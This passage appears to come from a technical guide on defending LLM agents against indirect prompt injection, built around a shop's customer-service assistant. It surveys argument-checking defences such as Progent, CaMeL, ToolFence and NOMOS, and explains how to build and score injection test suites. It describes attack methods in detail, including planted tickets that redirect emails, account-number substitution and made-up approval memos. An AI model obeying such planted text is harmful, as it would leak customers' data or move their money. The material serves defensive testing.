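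Some developers may prefer to keep all three properties and trust a stronger model. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's coding agent when it ran Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with that automatic review. The attempts came from 72 scenarios Anthropic had not seen. This is strong evidence that such attacks have become much harder, although the test covered coding, not customer service. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

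The shop can also keep all three properties but make one much narrower. Meta's example of an email assistant meets the rule if it can send messages only to trusted recipients. The shop's code could give the assistant a tool that replies only to the address on the customer's account, in plain text and with no images. The planted ticket could then make the assistant send her a misleading email, but it couldn't make the assistant send her details to a stranger.

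## Checking the arguments of permitted tool calls

In the lost-parcel attack, the assistant used `send_email`, which is on its allowlist because it needs the tool to answer customers. The harm came from one argument, the recipient's address, which the model copied from a planted ticket. Checking the tool's name can't catch this within-tool hijacking, because the tool is allowed.

*ToolFence* compares the tools that the user and the attacker need in each of AgentDojo's 629 test cases. In 85 cases, the attack needs only tools that the user's task already requires. Forty-two of these are among the 144 banking cases, where the user and the attacker often both want to send money. The overall figure of 17% given earlier probably also includes another 20 cases that involve no clear malicious tool call.

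### A policy for two of the shop's tools

The shop's code can also check a call's arguments before running it. A short policy for two of its tools might look like this:

| Check | `send_email` | `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted target | The address on the customer's account | An order on the customer's account |
| Source of the value | The customer database | The order database |
| Limit | Plain text, no images | The price paid; staff must approve anything over £100 |
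| Number of uses | One per customer message | One per order |

Suppose the customer with the missing parcel asks for written confirmation of her refund. The assistant requests `send_email` with her address as the recipient. The code checks that the address matches the one on her account and that the assistant hasn't already sent an email in reply to this message. Both checks pass, so the code sends the email.

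In the hijacked version, the assistant requests the same tool with the stranger's address. The code makes the same comparison and refuses the call. It doesn't use the model's output to determine where the address came from, so a planted paragraph can't get the call approved by describing the stranger as a member of staff.

The policy can't check whether a refund is deserved. If a planted ticket leads the assistant to treat every late parcel as eligible, the resulting refunds may have valid order numbers and correct amounts, so the policy only limits the loss. It also blocks some legitimate requests, such as one from a customer who wants the confirmation sent to her work address.

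A fixed policy suits the shop because its assistant has a narrow job. A personal assistant may have to pay any bill or write to any colleague, so the right recipient changes with each request. Progent, CaMeL and ToolFence determine which values to permit in different ways.

### Progent: rules written for each request

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to write the policy and ordinary code to enforce it.

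1. Before the assistant reads any outside text, the policy model reads the user's request and the list of tools. It writes rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions.
2. When the assistant proposes a call, the code applies the forbid rules, then the allow rules. It blocks any call that matches no rule and tells the assistant why, so that the assistant can continue with the task.
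3. After a tool returns new information, the policy model may propose a revised policy.
4. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether the revision would allow any call that the current policy blocks.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the software accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Suppose the current policy allows refunds of up to £40 per order. A revision that lowers the limit to £30 takes effect at once, but one that raises it to £60 needs approval because it would allow refunds that the current policy blocks, such as one for £50.

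The solver matters because the policy model revises the rules after reading tool results that an attacker may have written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection, apparently to an earlier version of Progent without the solver. With the solver, planted text can still mislead the policy model, but it can't widen the assistant's permissions unless someone or something approves the change.

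On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though software automatically approved every expansion of the policy. The initial policy without revisions lowered it to 2.5%. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so this review might not take much time. A later section covers an independent test in which the attacks adapted to Progent.

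An initial policy can be too broad. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran Progent's public code on the banking tasks with a 26-billion-parameter open model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded occurred in two tasks where the user asked to pay a bill. Neither request named the account to pay, so a policy written from the request couldn't specify the recipient and allowed payment to the attacker's account.

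The solver can't correct this mistake, because it only prevents a policy from becoming broader. If the initial policy allows payments to anyone, a revision that allows payments only to the attacker counts as a restriction and takes effect automatically.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents outside text from reaching the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text.

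1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a value from outside text, the interpreter gives that text to the reading model. This model has no tools and returns only the requested value, in a fixed format.
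4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, and either allows or refuses the call.

In one example, the program uses the reading model to find Bob's email address in a chat channel, then sends him a message about a meeting. An instruction planted in the channel can't add another tool call, because the program is already written and the planning model never reads the channel. But it could make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so separating the two models doesn't prevent within-tool hijacking. The tags can help prevent it by recording that the address came from a channel where outsiders may write, which lets the policy block any message to that address.

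The tags would give the shop two ways to stop the lost-parcel attack. The stranger's address would be tagged as coming from a ticket, and the customer's details would be tagged as shareable only with her and the staff. The second tag would stop the email even if the shop had wrongly marked tickets as a trusted source.

Planning everything in advance makes some tasks harder. The program can include branches, but the planning model has to write them all beforehand, and a customer's email may raise a problem that none of them covers. In the tests reported in *ToolFence*, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL. But when there was no attack, CaMeL with Alibaba's Qwen3-max completed only 43% of tasks, compared with 66% for the undefended assistant. The loss depends heavily on the model. Yu and colleagues report that in CaMeL's own evaluation, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points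 across six model configurations. The headline configuration completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without CaMeL.

Software can also inspect a whole written program before any tool runs, and Nikolaou and colleagues add such a check to CaMeL. Suppose a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. Without the check, CaMeL would detect that approval was missing only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. The check rejects the program at the start and shows the planning model which sequence of steps breaks the rule, so that the model can write a better program.

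### ToolFence: source, stage and number of uses

ToolFence lets the assistant choose each step as it goes, but gives it narrow permissions. Before the assistant starts, a separate model reads the user's request and the operator's descriptions of the tools, then writes a permission for each action the task needs. For each sensitive argument, the permission either gives an exact value from the request or specifies which tool result must supply the value. It also specifies when and how many times the assistant may take the action.

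Ordinary code then allows a call only if

correct stage AND correct tool AND correct arguments AND uses remaining > 0

Suppose a user authorises one payment of $100 to the company BillPay. A planted tool result leads the assistant to propose paying $100 to Mallory instead. The tool, amount and stage match the authorisation, but the recipient doesn't, so the code blocks the payment. Once the assistant has paid BillPay, the authorisation is used up, so the code would also block a second payment to BillPay.

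If the initial permissions leave out a step that turns out to be necessary, another model reviews the assistant's request for a new permission. The assistant must then propose the call again, and the code checks it as usual.

The researchers measured how many unauthorised calls would get through as they added each check. They used AgentDojo's banking tasks and Agent Security Bench (ASB), which simulates agents in ten fields.

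| Checks in use | Unauthorised calls admitted, AgentDojo Banking | Unauthorised calls admitted, ASB |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name only | 89.29% | 89.05% |
| Adding the source of each value | 84.52% | 79.60% |
| Adding the stage of the task | 45.24% | 39.80% |
| Adding the number of uses | 5.95% | 0% |

The code admitted every legitimate call at all four levels. The table reflects the mix of calls the researchers chose, so the 89% figure doesn't mean that 89% of real attacks would get past a tool allowlist. The researchers collected some of the calls from a small model under attack and built others to use a permission at the wrong stage or too many times. Of the 285 unauthorised calls across both benchmarks, the stage and use checks blocked 226, and the source check blocked 23.

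An experiment that removed one part of ToolFence at a time is better evidence for checking arguments. On ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time without a defence and 5.1% with all of ToolFence. Without the checks on argument values, the rate rose to 24.0%. The assistant completed only slightly fewer of users' tasks under attack with those checks (44.3%) than without them (45.0%). Removing the review of new permissions instead lowered the completion rate to 35.8%, which suggests that the initial permissions often lacked something the task needed.

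ToolFence is also much faster than CaMeL. On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, the average time was 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. ToolFence's developers ran this comparison using an adapted version of CaMeL, so an independent test might find a different gap.

All five banking calls that got past the full set of checks came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a "new landlord's". Checking the source of the number can't stop these calls, because the user supplied it. The shop's fixed policy would do better against a similar trick, since it allows email only to the address on file, whatever the customer types. An attacker would first have to persuade the customer to change that address.

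ToolFence is less effective against longer attacks. In the AgentLAB benchmark, attackers spread their instructions across several records so that a harmful step looks like a normal part of the task. With ToolFence in place, these attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time on Qwen3-max and 38.3% on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 76.3% and 82.1% without a defence. The reviewing model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad, so an attacker who can't get past the code may still succeed by misleading the model that decides what the code should allow.

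### Turning a written policy into checks

The shop already has rules that apply no matter what a customer asks, such as a limit on refunds. Yu and colleagues built NOMOS to turn a written policy into checks once, in advance, so no model has to write or apply the rules while the assistant is running.

1. Software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause with a tool and a condition from a list that a person has prepared. It does this five times.
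3. Ordinary code repairs or rejects rules that couldn't work with the available tools, and keeps those that appear in most of the five attempts.
4. The remaining rules check every tool call.

For example, an airline's policy doesn't let customers change basic economy flights. NOMOS turns this into a rule that blocks the flight-change tool when the booking is in basic economy.

The third step was essential. A retail policy required the assistant to identify each customer before doing anything else. The language model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have continued. Structural faults affected 29 of the 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of the 53 proposed retail rules. When the researchers turned off all the checks, 8 of the 14 finished airline rules and 3 of the 5 finished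 retail rules couldn't work.

A rule can also work as written but misstate the policy. A phone company's policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the language model produced a rule that forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue. The researchers found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. The shop could also test new rules by replaying its own past conversations.

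Replaying conversations doesn't catch every error. The basic economy rule also blocked customers from upgrading their cabin on the same flights, which the airline's policy allowed, but it blocked too few calls for the replay to flag it.

In simulated airline conversations, 66.3% of the undefended assistant's bookings, cancellations and other changes broke the encoded rules. NOMOS lowered this to 2.6%, and the assistant completed more tasks. On AgentDojo, the results varied with the type of work:

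| AgentDojo tasks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The loss on Slack was so large because the main rule blocks any recipient, channel or web address that the user hasn't named, and many Slack tasks require the assistant to find these by reading messages. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own with some knowledge of the attacks, which may have favoured NOMOS. This concern doesn't apply to the airline policy, which came with its benchmark.

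The zero for banking counts only attacks that achieved their stated goal. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, an injection still caused a payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed. A similar gap might let an injection trigger a refund from the shop to a genuine customer who wasn't owed one.

Requests to pay a bill show how these designs differ. Progent let the attacker's account through because the request named no recipient. NOMOS blocked the attacker's account but also the real payment, since the real account number appeared only in the bill. ToolFence can limit payments to account numbers from the bill the user named, which allows the real payment and blocks a number planted elsewhere. This check wouldn't help if the attacker had written the bill.

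### Links and images in answers

The assistant can also send data out without calling a tool, by putting it in the web address of an image or link in its answer, as EchoLeak showed. The shop should therefore treat each web address in an answer as an outgoing message.

Progent doesn't cover attacks on an assistant's written answers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL doesn't inspect those answers either, so a summary could pass on a planted instruction to forward a file, and the reader might follow it.

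With an *address allowlist*, code removes any unapproved web address from an answer. Approving whole websites may be too loose, since EchoLeak's image request went through an approved Microsoft service. The shop would do better to approve complete addresses. The model could give the number of a help page, and the code could insert that page's stored address, so a hijacked model couldn't add a customer's details to it. The shop could also block images altogether, since its answers rarely need them.

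Outgoing emails need the same check, because the recipient's email program may load images too. For office work, Yu and colleagues used a rule that blocks any message containing a web address the user didn't name. That rule would be too strict for the shop, whose customers seldom know the address of the help page they need. Checking web addresses also wouldn't stop the assistant from giving a customer a fraudster's phone number.

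The shop can also limit the protected information that the model receives. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested software that checks each tool call and removes protected information from the results before the model sees them. In simulated business systems, the share of trials with a leak or forbidden action fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests the assistants fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. In four answers, the model reconstructed a protected value that it had never received, so removing a value doesn't guarantee that it stays secret.

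### Asking a person

Some decisions don't fit a fixed rule. A £300 refund for a damaged table, for example, may depend on a photograph and the customer's explanation. The shop's code can hold the refund until a member of staff approves it.

For this kind of approval, Millstone and colleagues require that the assistant can't read or forge messages in the approval system, and that each approval applies only to the exact call the staff member saw. Otherwise, a hijacked assistant could get approval for £30 and then change the amount to £300. In their design, a held call counts as refused if nobody responds in time. They didn't test how well people make these decisions.

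The person approving the refund also needs information that the assistant didn't write. A hijacked assistant could give a convincing but false reason for the refund, so the approval screen should show the order, price and previous refunds taken directly from the shop's database.

People who receive too many approval requests may start approving them without reading them, a problem called *approval fatigue*. This may partly explain why so few testers refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's study. Tallam and Miller suggest letting the assistant read low-risk information without approval, asking for a quick confirmation when untrusted data affects a change within the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for payments and external messages.

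The decision can also depend on what the assistant has read. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label tools and document collections. Their rules then allow an action, block it or ask the user, depending on how information has moved between those tools and collections. With similar labels, the shop could pay a £20 refund automatically if the assistant had read only staff pages and the customer's order, but ask for approval if it had also read an old ticket.

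If the shop paid 400 refunds a day and one in 20 was for more than £100, staff would have to approve 20 a day instead of 400. An attacker who learned about the threshold could ask for many smaller refunds, so the shop would also need a limit on the total it refunds automatically each day.

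## How an injection test suite is built

To find out whether its allowlist and argument checks work, a shop has to attack a copy of its own assistant, in which refunds move no money and emails aren't delivered, and record what happens. Published benchmarks can't show this because any gap in the checks depends on the shop's own tools, policies and documents.

### The parts of a test case

An injection test case combines five things:

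- A legitimate task, such as answering a customer's question about a late refund.
- An attacker goal, such as sending that customer's details to an outside address.
- A position, which is the place where the tester plants the attacker's text.
- A wording family, which is the style in which the text presents the goal.
- A checker, which inspects what the system did and determines whether the task and the attacker's goal succeeded.

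The lost-parcel attack is placed in a past ticket and worded like a note from the shop's staff. To check whether the attacker's goal was met, code could search the test copy's outbox for any message to an address that isn't the customer's. A second check would confirm that the assistant told the customer the right refund date.

A security test needs a legitimate task because an assistant that did nothing would resist every attack. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sort requests into three types by how much they leave to the documents the assistant reads. The user may specify the action and all its details, name the action but leave the details to a document, or ask the assistant to do whatever the document says. They found that attacks succeeded much more often against the last type, so a suite made up only of precise requests would make an assistant look safer than it is.

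### How AgentDojo builds its cases

AgentDojo has four simulated environments, each with its own data and tools. In the office environment, for example, the agent uses tools to read and change an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. Debenedetti and colleagues marked places in this data, such as the body of an email, where a tester can insert an attack.

Each user task comes with a function that compares the environment before and after the run to check whether the agent completed the task, and a list of the tool calls that a correct solution needs. The list shows which data the agent will have to read, so the software can put the attack there. Each attacker goal has a similar function and list.

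The software then pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Later versions of AgentDojo are larger. *SecOPD* (2026) used one with 949 cases, 560 of them office work, so AgentDojo scores from two papers may not be based on the same tests.

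A suite that tests only one wording in one position could easily miss a serious weakness. In the original experiments with GPT-4o, a plain order to ignore previous instructions achieved the attacker's goal in about 5% of cases, while a message written as an important note from the user achieved it in 58%. Attacks also worked best near the end of the text that a tool returned.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a simpler benchmark that combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case assumes the agent has already called the right tool and supplies a prepared response containing the attacker's instruction, rather than running a full environment. The test records whether the agent calls the harmful tool next. If the goal is to steal data, GPT-4 invents the data and the test records whether the agent sends it on.

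This makes cases easy to write, but the test ends before it can show whether the agent would have finished the user's task. A defence that made the agent give up whenever it read a document would therefore get a perfect score. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, advise against using InjecAgent for future evaluations partly for this reason.

### Cases that don't test what they should

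Mistakes in individual test cases can also distort the results. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo tasks in which the attack replaced information the agent needed, such as the items and amount on a bill it had to pay. The agent then couldn't do its job even if it ignored the attack. Another task asked the agent to send someone a summary, and the checker required that person's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right summary failed if it also sent a second message. After the researchers corrected such cases, the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

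They found a larger error in Agent Security Bench, which ToolFence's developers used in the experiments described earlier. The benchmark added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. The attacker's tools were still available, so most of the original successes occurred because the benchmark had selected those tools for the agent.

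Other mistakes make an assistant look safer than it is. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft attacker instructions and found that about 30% lacked a detail the tool required. One told the agent to sell bitcoin without giving the currency to sell it for. An agent that stops to ask for the missing detail hasn't necessarily resisted the attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a similar problem with user tasks. Under its usual instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out an attacker's goal, but it often put off financial requests because they lacked detail, so the researchers told it that it had enough information to act.

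One remedy is to give the assistant each attacker goal directly, as though an authorised user had asked for it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo includes this check. If the assistant can't carry out the goal even then, its failure to do so under attack isn't evidence that it resists injection. The tester would have to switch off the shop's argument checks when trying goals that those checks should block.

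### What a retrieval system needs

AgentDojo puts each attack where the agent will read it. The shop's assistant, however, has to find a document before reading it, so its test suite should plant the attack text in a realistic index and run the search as usual.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a particular message. At the two easier levels, the assistant always read the contestant's email, along with one or nine others. At the two harder levels, the user asked about a subject and the assistant read only the ten most relevant emails. To succeed at these levels, the contestant's email had to be among those ten, get past any detector, and make the assistant call the right tool with the right arguments.

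The organisers recorded each of these stages separately, which is useful because a failed attack may have come close to succeeding. If the assistant tried to email a stranger but got the address slightly wrong, the shop should treat that result differently from one where the search never retrieved the planted text.

The test index should be a full copy of the shop's own. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) planted one document for each of 3,452 questions and tested samples of different sizes from one collection. As the samples grew, the planted documents generally appeared in the top ten less often, and attacks succeeded less often. A test index of a dozen pages would therefore exaggerate the danger. The earlier finding that collection size made no visible difference came from comparing collections on different subjects, so it doesn't contradict this one. Adding documents to a single collection makes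 it more likely that some of them answer the question well and push planted text out of the results.

The questions should come from real customers, with personal details removed. A tester who writes questions after reading the planted tickets may unknowingly repeat their words, which would make the tickets too easy to retrieve. The planted instruction also needs a suitable document around it, because Chang and colleagues never saw a bare instruction retrieved. The tester can add it to a copy of a real ticket on the same subject as the question.

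Real contexts are often long, and length can change the result. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini followed more attacks when it had more emails to read. Phan and colleagues paired each long case with a short one that had the same question and answer, so a difference between the two was more likely to come from length. To create the long cases, they kept the sentence that answered the question and had a model write 1,500–2,000 words on the same subject before and after it, with instructions not to mention the answer anywhere else. The shop could do something similar by changing how many passages its search returns.

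### Harmless instructions and harmful answers

The suite also needs documents that contain instructions but no attack. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that most instructions an agent meets are helpful, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Existing benchmarks contain few helpful instructions, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction in a document. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. On these tasks, two filters that look for injections reduced the agent's usefulness to almost nothing.

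Some harmless documents look suspicious. *PIBench* (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, 2026) tested assistants that assess loan applications, using 53 attacks and 25 genuine applications. One of the genuine applications came from a fence builder named Override Construction and another from a firm named Injection Molding Specialists. The shop's equivalents might be a help page that tells staff to ask for a photograph, a customer's request to cancel an order and a review of a product called Override.

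These documents are hard to label. In the test set for Rai's detector, the two labelling models disagreed so often about context-dependent sentences that roughly half of the matched pairs were broken up. A person should therefore read the shop's harmless set, which is small enough to read in full. The checker should also confirm that the assistant used the instruction properly, since the SecFid benchmark discussed earlier shows that a model can avoid obeying a text by leaving it out.

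Finally, some attacker goals should involve only the assistant's answer. A checker that looks only for emails and refunds would miss a link in the answer to a fraudulent repair service, or a false statement that the shop doesn't refund lost parcels. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a similar gap in AgentDojo, which had no mass-phishing goal until the institute's staff added one. In that test, the attacker tries to make the agent email a link to everyone the user is meeting that day.

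### A suite of 4,000 cases for the shop

The shop can build its own suite from a fairly small number of parts:

| Part | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 | Questions about policies, requests about particular orders, and open requests such as "please sort this out" |
| Attacker goals | 10 | Three leaks of private data, three unauthorised refunds or emails, two fraudulent links and two false or slanted answers |
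| Wording families | 5 | A plain order, a false claim of approval, an imitation of a staff procedure, a fake conversation, and an ordinary request with a plausible reason |
| Positions | 4 | An old email, a past ticket, an outside web page and the title field of a file |

Combining them gives

20 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 4,000 cases

The four positions are the routes for indirect injection described at the start. Text that a customer types into the chat needs separate tests, because the attacker and the user are then the same person. If the shop later connects tools made by another company, it should add their descriptions as a fifth position. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) planted identical text in either a tool's result or its description and compared 13 models. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the one that looked safer when the text was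 in the result looked less safe when it was in the description.

The shop can take attack wordings from public collections. Abdelnabi and colleagues released 208,095 different attacks from their contest and used a model to sort the methods of the successful ones into 12 families. Many of the attacks read like normal business emails, a type mostly missing from older template-based benchmarks.

For each case, software should add one planted document to a fresh copy of the index and customer records, run the task, and discard the copy. If all the planted documents stayed in the index together, they would push one another out of the search results. A refund issued in one case could also make a later case fail, because the policy allows only one refund per order.

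An injection test suite is cheap to run. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running AgentDojo's 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024, or 5.6 cents each. At that price, 4,000 cases would cost about $220. Most of the expense is the staff time needed to write the tasks and checkers.

### What to measure

| Measure | What the shop counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Cases in which the attacker's goal succeeds | All attacked cases |
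| Utility without attack | Tasks the assistant completes | All tasks run with nothing planted |
| Utility under attack | Cases in which the assistant completes the customer's task | All attacked cases |
| Retrieval rate | Cases in which the planted text enters the context | All attacked cases that depend on a search |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless documents that the system blocks or treats as attacks | All harmless documents tested |

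An assistant can answer the customer correctly and also leak her address, so attack success and utility under attack don't have to add up to 100%. Papers define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case only if the agent completes the task without any harmful side effect, while *SecOPD* counts any case in which the agent completes the task. The shop should choose one definition and keep to it.

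Suppose the search retrieves the planted text in 1,200 of the 4,000 cases, and the attacker's goal succeeds in 60. The retrieval rate is 30% and the attack success rate is 1.5%. But the attack succeeded in 5% of the cases in which the assistant read it, because

attack success rate = retrieval rate × success rate once retrieved

1.5% = 30% × 5%

The overall figure would be misleading if an attacker found a way to get the injected text retrieved more often. At the 94% average retrieval rate that Chang and colleagues achieved, and with the same 5% success rate after retrieval, 4.7% of attacks would succeed. The shop could lower the retrieval rate by improving its help pages, and the success rate after retrieval by changing the model or the checks on its tools.

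An average success rate over all ten goals can hide the most serious ones. NIST measured attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual goals varied widely. Attacks often succeeded in running the malicious program. They succeeded less often at mass theft of files, which would do far more damage than a harmless email. The shop should therefore report each goal separately and treat even one leaked record as a fault to investigate.

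### Repeated attempts

Models can give different responses to the same input, and an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. If p is 1.5%, an attacker who sends 50 emails has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

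NIST repeated each of its five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% when any success within the 25 attempts counted. The formula, applied to 57%, gives almost exactly 100%. It fails because the 57% is an average over goals of very different difficulty. Suppose one goal succeeded 90% of the time and another never did. Their average would be 45% after one attempt and 50% after 25, even if the attempts were fully independent. Testers should apply the formula to each case separately and then average the results.

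For the shop, this means running some cases several times instead of adding more. If an attack succeeds once in ten runs, a single run would most likely miss it, but an attacker who can send ten emails could well succeed.

### What a score of zero means

A suite may find no successful attacks at all. That doesn't establish that the true rate is zero, only that it is probably low. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tests would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

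(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no successes in 4,000 independent tests, the upper bound would be 0.075%, or about one in 1,300.

The shop can't use that figure, however, because its 4,000 cases aren't independent. They contain only 200 pairs of task and goal, each in 20 versions. If the shop's code blocks every email to an outside address, all 20 versions of an attack that relies on such an email will fail for the same reason, so the twentieth failure provides almost no new information.

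Statisticians often correct for this by calculating an effective number of tests:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions in each group and ρ is how closely their results agree, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. For the shop, n is 4,000 and m is 20.

| Agreement within each group (ρ) | Effective number of tests | Upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|
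| 0 | 4,000 | 0.075% |
| 0.5 | 381 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.5% |

The shop can't estimate ρ from a run in which every attack failed, but it could do so by running the same suite with some of the defences switched off. Even the last row may be too optimistic, since the 200 pairs reuse the same 20 tasks and ten goals.

In PIBench, Roelofs and colleagues report no false alarms in 400 runs on 25 harmless applications. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 0.75% if the runs were independent, but about 11% if every run on the same application gave the same result. The appropriate bound is probably somewhere in between, because the runs used 16 different models.

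Counting successful attacks takes the same care. *Render Before Reading* combined 130 pairs of task and goal with seven wordings, for 910 trials, and counted a pair as broken if any of the seven worked. This measure suits an attacker who can try several wordings. In the shop's example, the 60 successful cases might be all 20 versions of three pairs, or one version of each of 60 pairs. The attack success rate is 1.5% either way, but 1.5% of pairs are vulnerable in the first scenario and 30% in the second. The first might need one new rule, while the second would suggest a more general weakness.

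These calculations apply only to attacks like the ones in the suite. A real attacker doesn't choose at random from the shop's five wording families, and may use wording that fits none of them. Ma and colleagues found that a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look much better than it is against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Checking the result with code or a model

For most of the shop's attacker goals, ordinary code can check whether an attack succeeded by comparing the system's state before and after each run. It can look up whether a refund went through, who received an email and whether the email contained a customer's address. These checks are fast, give the same result every time and don't follow instructions hidden in the text they examine.

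Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model to judge test runs because an attack that hijacked the assistant might also hijack a judge that read the record of the run. This error would be especially bad because the most persuasive attacks would be the most likely to go missing from the results.

A checker written in code tests only for what its author foresaw. The AgentDojo checker that required exactly one new message had this weakness. A checker should test for the outcome that matters, in this case that the right person received a correct summary, and a separate check should cover harmful side effects. For the shop's refunds, one check might confirm that the customer received the money she was owed, and another that no other payment was made.

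Code can also check for some attack goals that affect only the answer. If each planted link has a unique web address, a simple search of the answer can find it. For a slanted recommendation, the tester could have the assistant put the recommended product in a separate field, then compare that field with and without the planted review. PIBench similarly examines the risk score and verdict in the assistant's structured output.

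That leaves false statements in ordinary prose, which can take too many forms for a simple search. To catch these, the shop could use a model as a judge, giving it only the assistant's answer and a correct answer written by staff, without the planted document. This reduces the judge's exposure to the attack, though the answer might still repeat part of it. Staff should also check a sample of the verdicts. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a model to label contest entries as attacks or not, then checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 198. Deciding whether an answer is slanted is harder, so the shop shouldn't assume that its own judge would do as well.

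### Attacks that work in many domains

AgentBeats, a contest run by the cloud company Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley, provides evidence that a shop needs to test more than attacks about parcels and refunds. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes how 22 teams each built an attacking agent and a defending agent, all using the same open model. The attacker could revise its text after each round, while the defender started afresh. An attack counted as a success only if a harmful result, such as a changed verdict or an order 50 times too large, appeared in a specific field of the defender's output.

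The final round had 21 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen and produced 1,433 successful attacks. Lambda sorted these into ten groups by their style of argument. Four of the groups contained 664 attacks, or 46% of the total, and together succeeded in 14 scenarios. The attacks in one group cited a made-up prior approval, with a memo and an approval code. This worked on an agent that reviewed expense claims and on one that reordered industrial supplies, and a similar attack could be written for the shop's refunds.

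The other six groups each stayed mostly within one scenario, so the shop still needs attacks written for its own business. All the agents used the same fairly small model, so some of the shared styles may exploit weaknesses specific to that model. But *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found a similar pattern across several models in a separate public contest. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and achieved 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours in the contest.

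This is a good reason to include several wording families instead of many paraphrases of one. In AgentBeats, three different styles of attack succeeded in a single email-sorting scenario, so testing only one style would have missed the other two, however many attempts were made. But about 9% of the successful attacks had an almost identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word different. The shop should keep a few close variants of any attack that succeeds or nearly succeeds, because their results are the most likely to change when it updates the system.

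### Held-out cases and reruns

A suite's score becomes less informative once staff start fixing the failures it reveals. They might block the exact phrase in a planted ticket, which would improve the score without making the assistant much safer. The usual precaution is to hold out some cases that nobody uses to design or adjust the defences.

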